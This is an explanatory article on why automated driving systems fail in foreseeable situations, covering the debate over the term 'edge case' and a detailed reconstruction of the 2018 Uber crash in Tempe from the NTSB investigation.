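# Edge cases and known cases in autonomous driving: why systems fail on situations their designers expected

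## Rare situations, expected situations and the parts of a driving system

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all of the driving of a road vehicle within stated conditions. These conditions, called the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and light for which the engineers designed the system. One system's domain might include city streets at any hour but not snow. Robotaxis, the driverless taxis that Waymo (owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet) and its competitors run in several American cities, use automated driving systems. Driver assistance functions, by contrast, support a human driver who stays responsible throughout. One example is automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when its software computes that a collision is imminent.

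Many well-documented failures inside a system's own domain involved situations its designers had listed, or could have found in traffic law and crash statistics, such as a person crossing a road at night away from a crosswalk, a stopped school bus or a closed lane. A common explanation for failures inside the domain is that the system met an "edge case", roughly a situation so rare that nobody could have prepared for it, but this fits only some of them. Knowing what happens between light reaching a sensor and the brakes taking hold makes it easier to understand how a system can fail on something its designers expected.

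### One pedestrian, stage by stage

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb in the middle of a block at night and walks across a wide road, towards the lane where a robotaxi is travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour).

A driving system first senses its surroundings, using cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record shape and colour, but at night they depend on headlights and street lamps. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives an object's distance and outline even in the dark. Radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures how fast an object is closing on the car, but it gives only a coarse outline. Radar can have trouble distinguishing a person walking at right angles to the car's path from a signpost, because both close on the car at about the same speed.

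Detection software then looks for groups of pixels or laser points that belong to one physical object, and gives each candidate a score. Engineers set the threshold that a score must reach for the candidate to count as an object. A low threshold produces false alarms, meaning reactions to hazards that are not there, and a high one can miss a woman in a dark coat at 60 metres. Classification labels the object, for example as a pedestrian, bicycle or vehicle. Tracking links the detections of one object over time to work out its speed and direction, which a single camera or lidar snapshot does not contain. If the label keeps changing and the software starts a new track each time, it loses the woman's history and treats her as a stationary object that has just appeared. This happened before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

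Engineers call these steps, together, perception. They produce a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a class. Prediction takes the list and estimates where each object will go next. The estimate depends a good deal on the class, since software that expects cars to follow lanes has to allow for pedestrians who turn, stop or run.

The car needs a forecast because of the distance it takes to stop. That distance is *d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes engage and *a* the deceleration. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, *d* is about 39 metres. The woman walks at 1.4 metres per second and the lane is 3.5 metres wide, so she spends 2.5 seconds in it, during which an unbraked car covers 50 metres. If the software reacts only once she has entered the lane, a car less than 39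 metres away at that moment cannot stop before reaching her. A forecast made two seconds earlier, when she is still 2.8 metres outside the lane, gives the car another 40 metres, which is enough to stop in all these cases. But a prediction model built on the assumption that people cross at crosswalks will not produce that forecast. It will predict that she walks along the kerb or stands still there, even though perception has her position and speed right.

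Planning chooses the car's own path and speed. Typically the planner generates many candidate paths and picks the one with the lowest total penalty for collision risk, broken traffic rules and discomfort. Hard braking for a shadow can cause a rear-end crash, so designers often make the planner slow to brake on weak evidence. This also delays braking when the weak evidence comes from a real pedestrian. Finally, the control software turns the plan into steering and brake pressure. *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) divides a system in much the same way, into perception, planning and control, on the grounds that a failure needs to be investigated and repaired in the subsystem where it arose.

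Driverless services add another part, remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere answers the vehicle's questions or suggests a path. Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years and supplied much of the vocabulary discussed below. His 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* lists the conditions that remote assistance depends on. The vehicle has to detect that it needs help, which is hard because learned models tend to be over-confident on unfamiliar input. The assistant needs a good grasp of the situation, sometimes including what happened before the call, and enough time and control over the vehicle to resolve the problem. The vehicle cannot catch human errors, such as a misread traffic light, so the company needs training and monitoring that keep them rare.

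According to Koopman, a remote assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a scene. The car has perhaps five seconds before it reaches the woman crossing the road, so remote assistance cannot prevent this collision. It can matter a great deal just afterwards, when somebody has to work out whether a person on the ground was struck or tripped, and whether the car may move.

Some newer systems replace most of these stages with an end-to-end model, one learned network that goes from sensor data to a driving path. Such a network need not produce a list of objects, so an engineer may be unable to look up whether the software classified the woman as a pedestrian. Jeremy Carlson, who leads research on autonomous driving at S&P Global Mobility, told Tech Brew, a technology news outlet, that end-to-end models give a vehicle more capacity to reason through scenes it has never encountered.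 Koopman grants that they reach sophisticated behaviour with less engineering up front, but speculates that bad behaviour, once learned, is hard to remove because somebody has to work out which training data would change it. Neither man supports his view with measurements. The two views are compatible, since a model could handle new situations better and still be harder to correct.

### The dispute over the label

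In September 2025 a Waymo car drove around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing and its stop signs extended, and federal regulators opened an investigation. Baron's newspaper report, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, says that Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called the incident an "edge case" for a robotaxi. Tech Brew, by contrast, wrote that many robotaxi mishaps are not edge cases because the situations are relatively common, and gave Waymo's trouble with school buses as its example. In the same article, Carlson spoke of "relatively known scenarios" but added that they can still be complex to drive through.

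Baron reports only two words of Mawakana's description, and Mawakana may have meant only that the situation was difficult. But the disagreement is partly about definitions, and specialists also disagree about those.

One family of definitions starts from rarity on the road. Sonntag, Vater and colleagues, in *Detecting Edge Cases from Trajectory Datasets Using Deep Learning Based Outlier Detection*, trace it to Koopman and Wagner's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017). Koopman, Kane and Black explain it in detail in a paper excerpted on the Safe Autonomy blog as *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019). They define an edge case as "a rare situation that will occur only occasionally ...". They measure "rare" against a fleet. Most drivers will never see a situation that occurs once in a million miles, but a fleet that covers two million miles a week meets it about twice a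 week. They also require that the design and requirements process has not captured the situation, so an edge case stops being one as soon as the developer has identified and handled it.

In *A Systematic Approach Towards the Definition of the Terms Edge Case and Corner Case*, Vater, Sonntag and colleagues (2023) reviewed how other researchers used the terms and adapted this definition. In the version that Sonntag and colleagues quote, an edge case may be novel as well as rare, and it must be a boundary case of one parameter, such as an extreme value of speed or light. Including novel cases covers things like electric scooters, which, as Rahmani and colleagues explain, counted as edge cases when they first appeared on the streets and may since have become common. The 2023 wording drops the condition about the design process, so a situation can still be an edge case after years on a developer's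 list.

Standards bodies define "edge case" more narrowly, by the parameter values in a scenario. A scenario is a described course of events on the road, and its parameters are conditions a tester can vary, such as speed and light. The British Standards Institution's *Edge case* (2022) defines an edge case as a single parameter value that is rare but plausible, and a corner case as a combination of such values. Connected Automated Driving's *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021) quotes a German-American specification in which a corner case combines values that are each within the system's capabilities and are difficult only together. The two definitions of a corner case therefore differ on whether its individual values are unusual.

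Koopman's 2026 essay redefines an edge case as anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, however common it is on the road. In his example, the training data form two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days. A frozen road lies far outside both clusters. A road that is damp after rain lies between them, and the model may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. Both roads are edge cases. He concludes that an automated vehicle that makes a mistake without an equipment defect has "by definition" met an edge case.

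These definitions have consequences for responsibility. If rarity on the road is the test, outsiders can check a claim that something was an edge case, for example by counting school buses. The 2019 condition about design also implies that once a developer has identified a situation and says it has fixed the problem, a second failure of the same kind no longer qualifies, a point that defenders of robotaxis rarely mention. It becomes hard to say that a company should have prepared for something that really is rare, because in ordinary speech people easily take "rare" to mean "excusable". Koopman, Kane and Black meant the reverse, as their phrase about design attention shows. They may have been too confident about common situations, though. They wrote that even difficult combinations that occur frequently "will be identified during system design". That may be true, but a system can still fail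 to handle a situation that its designers identified.

Under the training-data definition, calling a situation an edge case cannot excuse a system's mistake, because the situation gets that label from the mistake. Koopman wants this, because he objects to public-relations staff using the term to deflect embarrassing news stories. But the term then no longer distinguishes a school bus from a freak event, so nobody can use it to say that a developer failed at something ordinary. Koopman accepts this too. He thinks it is legitimate to ask whether someone should have dealt with the situation beforehand, but he treats that as a separate question.

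"By definition" is also open to a factual objection. A car can detect a pedestrian, forecast her path correctly and still hit her because a hand-written rule in the planner delays braking by a second. More training data would not fix that rule. This objection is stronger for a system built in stages than for an end-to-end model, where nearly everything is learned. In a footnote, Koopman expects some readers to object, but he takes their objection to be about whether better training is possible, which is a different point.

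### Four separate questions

Much of the confusion about edge cases comes from mixing up how often a situation occurs on the road, how often it occurs in the training data, whether it is on the designers' list of hazards, and whether the system handles it.

Traffic counts, school timetables and crash records show how common something is on the road, and they are largely public. Training sets are not public, and something common on the road can be scarce in them. Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its makers had not trained it in rain or around construction zones. Company documents show whether a hazard is on the list, but they usually become public only when an investigator asks for them. Some lists are public, including one that Koopman and Fratrik published in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects,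 and Events?* so that validation would not leave gaps through "missing known issues", though they conceded that no such list is likely to be complete. Only tests and service records can show whether the system copes with a hazard.

The answers can combine in almost any way. School buses are common and the law on them is old, so any American developer should expect them, yet a Waymo car drove around one. Mawakana's label makes sense if she was referring to training data or difficulty, and Tech Brew's objection makes sense if it was about what is common on the road. A citywide power outage is rare but easy to foresee. One in San Francisco in December 2025 left hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in traffic, and Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, notes that such events are inevitable and that Waymo had not trained its cars for this one.

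An edge case is a situation that is rare on the road but still needs a designed response. A known case is one that the designers listed, or that was plainly foreseeable from law and traffic statistics, whether or not the system handles it. A situation can be both, as the power outage was, because designers can know or be expected to know about a situation even if it is rare.

The international standard ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even though no component has broken. The sensors and computers work as built, but the design is not good enough for the scene in front of the car. Engineers who follow the standard sort scenarios into four areas, according to whether they know of the scenario and whether the system behaves hazardously in it.

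- Known and safe: the developer has described the scenario and has evidence that the system copes.
- Known and unsafe: the developer has described the scenario, and the system behaves hazardously in it.
- Unknown and unsafe: the system would behave hazardously, and nobody has thought of the scenario yet.
- Unknown and safe: nobody has thought of it, and the system would cope anyway.

The work is to enlarge the known, safe area and shrink the two unsafe ones. Rahmani and colleagues stress the search for unknown hazards and for triggering conditions, the standard's term for features of a scene that set off hazardous behaviour. They regard edge cases as examples of these. Discovering an unsafe scenario only moves it from the unknown area to the known one, and it remains unsafe until somebody changes the design or excludes the scenario from the operational design domain. Waymo's engineering director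 Pierre Kreitmann told Baron that a car might avoid freeways in heavy rain, which would be an exclusion of this kind.

School buses, closed lanes and night-time crossings belong in the known, unsafe area when a system fails on them, but the developer may have classified them as known and safe. For example, a developer might list "pedestrian crossing at night" in a catalogue, run a few easy tests and record a pass. A search for novel scenarios will not find this error, because the scenario is already in the catalogue. Discussing edge cases draws attention to unknown scenarios and away from weak test evidence for scenarios already considered safe.

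### How ordinary the night-time crossing is

Official statistics leave little doubt that a designer could foresee fatal pedestrian crashes in the dark and away from intersections. *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from NHTSA, the US federal road-safety regulator, reports that 7,080 pedestrians died in traffic crashes in 2024, the latest year with figures. Of these deaths, 76% happened in the dark and 20% in daylight. Most (73%) happened away from intersections, while 18% happened at intersections and 9% at other locations, such as road shoulders, sidewalks and parking lanes.

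NHTSA does not give the share of deaths that were both in the dark and away from an intersection, but its two percentages imply that it was between 49% and 73%. National Academies' *Improving Pedestrian Safety at Night* (2025) reports light and location together for 2010 to 2020. In 2020, 5,357 of the 6,344 deaths with known light and location happened away from intersections, and 78.79% of those 5,357 were in the dark. That is about 4,220 deaths, or two-thirds of the total. The two publications group locations differently, and NHTSA's non-intersection group is smaller. If 79% of the deaths in that group were also in the dark, the share for 2024 would be closer to 58%. By either estimate, the woman in the example, crossing midblock at night, is in the typical situation of an American pedestrian death.

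The typical case also happens in clear weather. In the National Academies' tables, about 54% of the deaths with known light and weather happened in the dark under clear skies. Nearly 90% happened outside marked crosswalks.

These figures are shares of deaths, so they do not show how often a car meets someone crossing in the dark without harm. They also reflect where human drivers fail, and Safe Autonomy warns against validating a system only on such situations, because software may handle them perfectly yet fail at things people do safely every day. Driving correctly past a stopped school bus may be one of those things. But a share this large is enough to show that a designer should have expected a person on the road at night.

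The table sorts five situations by what a designer could have known. Developers seldom publish what their training data contain, so it is unknown whether the data included most of these situations.

| Situation | On the road | Could designers foresee it? | Handling | Sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person crossing midblock in the dark | Common | Yes, from crash statistics | Fatal crash in Tempe, 2018 | Known case |
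| Stopped school bus with lights flashing | Common on school days | Yes, from traffic law | A Waymo car drove around one, September 2025 | Known case |
| Road worker holding a stop sign on a pole | Common at construction sites | Yes | Turns on telling a held pole from a fixed one | Known case, possibly an untrained combination |
| City-wide power outage | Rare | Yes, in general terms | Hundreds of Waymo cars stalled, December 2025 | Edge case, though foreseeable |
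| Person carrying a disco ball down the street | Very rare | Not specifically | General vision software copes fairly well, by one developer's account in Tech Brew | Edge case |

The disco ball in the table comes from Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, who gave it to Tech Brew as an example of a truly unexpected sight. Olson finds situations that depend on human behaviour trickier than strange objects, because they require reasoning.

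### Ordinary things in unfamiliar combinations

The road worker, an example from Koopman, is the hardest of the five to sort. Any good training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If the sign's pole is fixed in the ground and a person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they intend to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The objects and their arrangement are almost the same in both cases, but the correct behaviour is different.

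Other clues help, but none is enough on its own. The worker probably wears a high-visibility vest. The construction site may be in view, or it may be round a corner. A detailed map, if it is up to date, might show that no permanent sign stands there. Similar problems arise around schools, where a crossing guard's paddle means stop only when the guard holds it out, and a pupil may have a stop sign printed on a T-shirt.

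Definitions based on the extreme value of one parameter miss this kind of difficulty, because nothing in the scene is extreme. Safe Autonomy gives a similar corner case that combines expected conditions: an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. It counts this as an edge case only if the combination is infrequent and the conditions together affect the system in a way that none does alone. It proposes testing essentially all such combinations to find which ones cause trouble.

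That is a large undertaking, to judge by accident data from a German research project. Neurohr (2021), in *VVMethods Approach for dealing with Edge Cases*, counted how many "criticality phenomena", meaning factors associated with raised danger, each accident in human traffic involved. About 55% of the urban accidents combined between four and seven. One collision between a car and a pedestrian combined sixteen, among them rain, a slippery road and poor light. With only twenty yes-or-no factors there are already some 137,000 ways to choose between four and seven of them, before anyone varies a speed or a distance. (In 94 accidents the count was zero, either because the accident had no relevance to automated vehicles or because the catalogue of factors was incomplete.)

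A catalogue that lists "pedestrian at night" and "rain" as separate entries, with a test for each, therefore leaves the combination untested. Darkness and rain coincide in pedestrian deaths more often than chance would predict. In the National Academies data, 84% of pedestrian deaths in rain happened in the dark, compared with 73% of those in clear weather. Roughly 4,200 pedestrians died in dark and rain over eleven years, so a developer can find this combination in crash records without waiting for a car to encounter it.

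## The Tempe crash of 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the northbound lanes of North Mill Avenue, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and an experimental automated driving system. The system was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

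The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber gave the investigators the car's logs, so they could reconstruct what the software had computed at each moment.

According to the car's logs, radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the software tracked her until the car hit her. Early accounts wrongly assumed that the car had not detected her in the dark. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018), written within about two months of the crash, described this supposed failure as shocking and tried image-recognition programs on the dash-camera footage to find her sooner. The footage made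 the street look darker than it was. Four nights after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards the site and could see a colleague in dark clothes, standing with a bicycle, from 637 feet.

### A crossing that Uber had trained its staff for

The crash happened inside the system's operational design domain. Uber limited its testing around Tempe to non-highway roads, speeds up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow, but did not restrict lighting conditions. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the car was travelling at about 45 mph, the posted limit.

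By then Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators, including the one in the crash, told investigators that they "routinely" encountered jaywalking pedestrians while the software was driving. In its analysis, the NTSB changed this to "occasionally" without explanation. Uber's training course put new operators on a closed track with motorised dummies, partly to teach them to look out for jaywalkers. Uber therefore regarded midblock crossings as a hazard its operators would face, so its own evidence makes this a known case, even without the national statistics.

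The exact spot was less predictable. Ornamental brickwork on the median looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. But foot traffic was light. A count in June 2018 found 66 pedestrians in 24 hours along about 500 feet of road, and a musical event nearby probably raised the number. Ten years of crash records for the stretch contained no pedestrian injuries. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the report that the sequence of events was predictable "except for the exact time and place".

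*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, cites the crash among the reasons for validation "focusing on rare events and recovery behaviors". The crash gives little support for focusing on rare events, because Uber could have found this situation without searching for them.

### The last six seconds

Uber's software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other" (unknown). It gave most objects a goal, which was a guess at what something of that class normally does in that place. A vehicle in a traffic lane had the goal of following the lane. The software then predicted the object's path from its goal and its tracking history (its earlier positions).

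The table shows these steps for Herzberg. She was walking from the median towards the right-hand kerb, and the Uber car was in the right-hand through lane.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, by radar | None; not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other, by lidar | Stationary | None; software starts a new history |
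| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, by lidar | Stationary | None; history lost |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and left through lane | None; history lost at every change |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None; history lost |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | None |
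| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Suppression ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

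The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Before the final second, the car was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

Because the software predicted that the object ahead would stay where it was, its plan at 1.5 seconds before impact was to pass the object on the right. Herzberg was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later the plan was no longer possible.

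### How the forecast went wrong

Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path and had to rely mostly on the new label.

The software's classifications led it to mispredict Herzberg's path. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", treating it as stationary and not considering it an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. Herzberg was moving across the lanes from left to right, but each time her label changed, the software left her earlier movement out of its calculation.

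A rough calculation from the investigators' figures shows that a straight line through her earlier positions would have predicted the conflict, even without a label. At 5.6 seconds before impact, she was about 10 feet from the median kerb. At 3.9 seconds, she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 20 feet from the kerb, judging by the lane widths. She had covered about 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or about 1.8 metres per second. At that pace, she would cross the 13.6-foot lane and enter the Uber car's lane about 1.6 seconds before impact. The lidar placed her partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds. At 3.9 seconds, the car was still 243 feet (74 metres) away, and stopping in that distance would have taken a deceleration of about 2.7 metres per second squared, far short of emergency braking.

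Peter Ladkin, a system-safety specialist in Bielefeld, made the same point in a message to other safety engineers a few days before the board adopted its report. His *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (2019) relied on a press article about the findings. He noted that software that restarts an object's trajectory at every new label cannot conclude that the object, "whatever we think it is", is moving into the car's path. He thought any decent process for identifying hazards would have caught this problem and the unsuitable set of object categories. He seems right about the restarted trajectory, since an engineer could have found that problem on paper by asking what happens when a label alternates.

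The NTSB gives no reason for the rule that discards an object's earlier positions when its label changes. One possible reason is that a changed label can mean the tracker has confused two neighbouring objects, in which case the earlier positions would distort the forecast. But the rule is safe only if labels are usually stable, and Herzberg's label kept changing.

Unstable labels and lost histories also occur in other software. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a roadside system that correctly labelled 47 of 48 road users for most of the time it tracked them. But the system switched one object's label between several classes while its estimate of the object's size was still growing. The researchers suggest adding memory so that the software favours the most probable class over the whole track.

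*ADPerf* (2025), a study of how driving software behaves when its computations run late, found that the software can also lose an obstacle's earlier positions when it drops too many sensor frames. Its tracking module counted some obstacles as gone, and when they reappeared in the next frame without their earlier positions, the software predicted their paths poorly. The simulated car in that test replanned repeatedly until it froze, whereas the car in Tempe kept driving. The loss of earlier positions is therefore not peculiar to Uber, although neither study shows how often it affects cars on the road.

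### Could the car handle jaywalkers?

Many news reports gave a simpler explanation. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, wrote that the car did not stop because "it wasn't programed to react to jaywalkers". WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) attributed the crash to the car's failure to recognize the pedestrian and to a braking system that Uber had not designed to avoid an imminent collision. The simpler explanation rests on the investigators' statement, quoted in Fortune (2019), that the system design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

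That sentence is misleading on its own. Elsewhere in the final report, NTSB explains that the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but might still predict a midblock path for them from their observed speed and direction. It could do this only if it continually detected them and classified them as pedestrians. The report's analysis also says that the software could identify pedestrians and relied on consistent tracking and classification to predict their paths.

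The car's method for handling jaywalkers depended on a stable, correct label. The software never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian, although Smart Cities Dive lists "pedestrian" among the labels it gave her. The investigators describe the software as classifying objects by combining lidar, radar and camera data, and that description does not mention crosswalks. Yet the investigators' sentence about Herzberg seems to blame the wrong label on her location ("because she was crossing" where there was no crosswalk). The missing crosswalk mattered at the next stage, where it determined whether the software assigned a pedestrian a goal.

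The difference matters because an easy test, such as one with an adult in plain view and no bicycle, could have missed it. The software might well have kept labeling that person a "pedestrian" long enough to predict a crossing. The investigators do not describe Uber's tests of this situation, so it is unknown whether the company relied on such a test.

A person pushing a bicycle is an ordinary sight but fits two of Uber's classes at once. The label "bicycle" was partly correct, but it came with a goal that suits someone riding a bicycle, and Herzberg was walking. The NTSB does not explain why the lidar software kept changing its classification. It also does not describe the training data, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Herzberg would count as an edge case under Koopman's definition, which depends on those data.

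### Why the brakes did not engage

Despite its earlier bad forecasts, the software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, at 5 metres per second cubed. The brakes therefore needed 1.4 seconds (7 ÷ 5) to go from nothing to the deceleration cap. If avoiding a collision required more than these limits allowed, the software classified the situation as an emergency.

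When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second or until the operator took over. During this phase, called action suppression, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually. It would not brake hard merely to soften the impact.

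Together, these rules rarely allowed the car to brake hard in an emergency. A car that needs to brake at more than 7 metres per second squared to stop short of an obstacle will need to brake even harder a second later, because at 45 mph it will have travelled another 20 metres. The car could brake hard only if the danger eased during the wait, for example because a vehicle ahead sped up again. If the obstacle stayed in its path, the car would always sound the alert and slow gradually, at least as the investigators describe the rules.

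The logged speeds and timeline are detailed enough to calculate what braking would have prevented the crash. The following figures come from that calculation and do not appear in the investigators' report.

- At 2.6 seconds the car was travelling at 19.9 metres per second and had about 50 metres to go. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of *v*²/2*d* = 19.9²/(2 × 50), or about 4 metres per second squared. Allowing for the slow build-up under the jerk limit raises this to about 5, still below the cap.
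- At about 2.2 seconds the car passed the last point from which it could have stopped within both limits. The software's latest forecast was that a bicycle would travel along the neighbouring lane.
- At 1.2 seconds the speed was 19.3 metres per second and the distance 22.3 metres, so stopping required about 8.4 metres per second squared, above the cap. The jerk limit would not have let the brakes reach even 7 before impact.
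- At 0.2 seconds, when the suppression ended, the car was about 3.5 metres from her and no brakes could have stopped it.

The collision counted as unavoidable only under limits Uber had chosen for its software, which allowed less braking than the Volvo was capable of. Tempe police calculated that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 metres per second squared. In theory, full braking that began 1.2 seconds before impact would have stopped it a metre or two short of Herzberg. Real brakes take a few tenths of a second to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

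Removing only the one-second wait would not have helped much. With the jerk limit still in place, braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have lowered the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Predicting the collision earlier would have helped far more than reacting faster to the late prediction.

Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking because it feared false alarms, which was reasonable. Ladkin thought some of the reported reasons for the delay were poor, such as sparing an executive a jerky ride, but accepted the risk of rear-end collisions as a good reason. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. The investigators do not say how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

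The risk of false alarms does not justify designing the software not to brake when braking could only reduce the impact. By the time that rule applied, the software had already spent a second checking the hazard and still predicted a collision. The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing braking may be technically reasonable, but finds that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

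The one-second wait was also supposed to give the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her when it began. The alert came when the wait ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Both were switched off whenever Uber's software, rather than a person, was driving the car. Uber and Volvo gave investigators two reasons for this: Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the brake module could not prioritize one system's commands if both sent them.

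Ladkin defends, in general, switching off one of two overlapping safety systems, because if both run, engineers have to analyse every way they might interact, which he calls "a monster task". He also thought that using different frequencies would surely have been better, and Uber did that after the crash. The bigger problem was that Uber's replacement, unlike Volvo's system, would not brake to soften an impact. The NTSB concludes that switching off the Volvo functions without replacing their full capabilities removed a layer of protection.

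Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. In the simulation, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on at 1.4 seconds, without any driver action. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations because slowing down gave her time to walk clear of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

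These results deserve some caution because Volvo was assessing its own product, and the model assumed ideal sensors, a straight path and a constant walking pace. The simulation therefore left out unstable perception, the central problem for Uber's software that night. The results are also hard to reconcile with the system's stated limits. NTSB says that the function for pedestrians and cyclists worked at up to 43 mph and could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. The Uber car was travelling at between 43 and 44 mph when the simulated brakes came on. A reduction of 30 mph would leave 13 or 14 mph, more than the simulated impact speeds. There may be a simple explanation, but the investigators do not give one.

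Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation separate from Volvo, restaged the crash on a closed course, using the same car model at the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Because the test used real sensors, it is better evidence than the simulation was that Volvo's system would have helped, but not that the system would have prevented the collision.

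### The operator and the company

The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the operator, who failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds continuously. Her last look down began 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and ended about 1 second before impact.

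Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. That estimate is probably cautious, because the car was about 38 metres away two seconds before impact and needed about 21 metres to stop when braking at 0.92 g.

The operator's distraction explains why nobody corrected the software's mistake, but the mistake itself had other causes. The NTSB treats errors as normal in an experimental system and examines what safeguards were in place. It found that Uber "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of the software's limitations, including the software's failure to classify Herzberg and predict her path. The NTSB therefore lists the company's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors in its probable cause, along with ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency,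 the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. The operator had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode.

Uber had weakened this protection too. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber also knew that some operators used their phones despite a ban. Cameras filmed the operators, and although supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, they found 18 operators breaking the ban between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

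The board's statement of probable cause also mentions Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired (blood tests found methamphetamine) and weak oversight of testing by Arizona's transport department. The board does not assign legal blame. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) uses the crash to model who was responsible for what. It reports that Uber settled the family's civil case out of court and that prosecutors said in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable.

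### Changes after the crash

Uber stopped all road testing the next day and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had reversed nearly every design choice that had played a part:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk could have the goal of crossing the road.
- The one-second suppression was gone, and the car would brake hard even if it could only soften an impact.
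- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, which cuts the time to reach the braking cap from 1.4 seconds to 0.35.
- Volvo's warning and emergency braking stayed on, with Uber's radars on a new frequency and rules for which system had priority.

Uber also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the investigation's files, says that Uber had planned some changes before the crash but does not specify which ones.

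With only the new braking rules in force, the car in Tempe would have started to brake 1.2 seconds before the recorded impact and hit Herzberg at about 23 mph, again calculated from the logged speeds. The lower speed could have greatly improved her chances of survival, but preventing the collision would have required the changes to perception and prediction.

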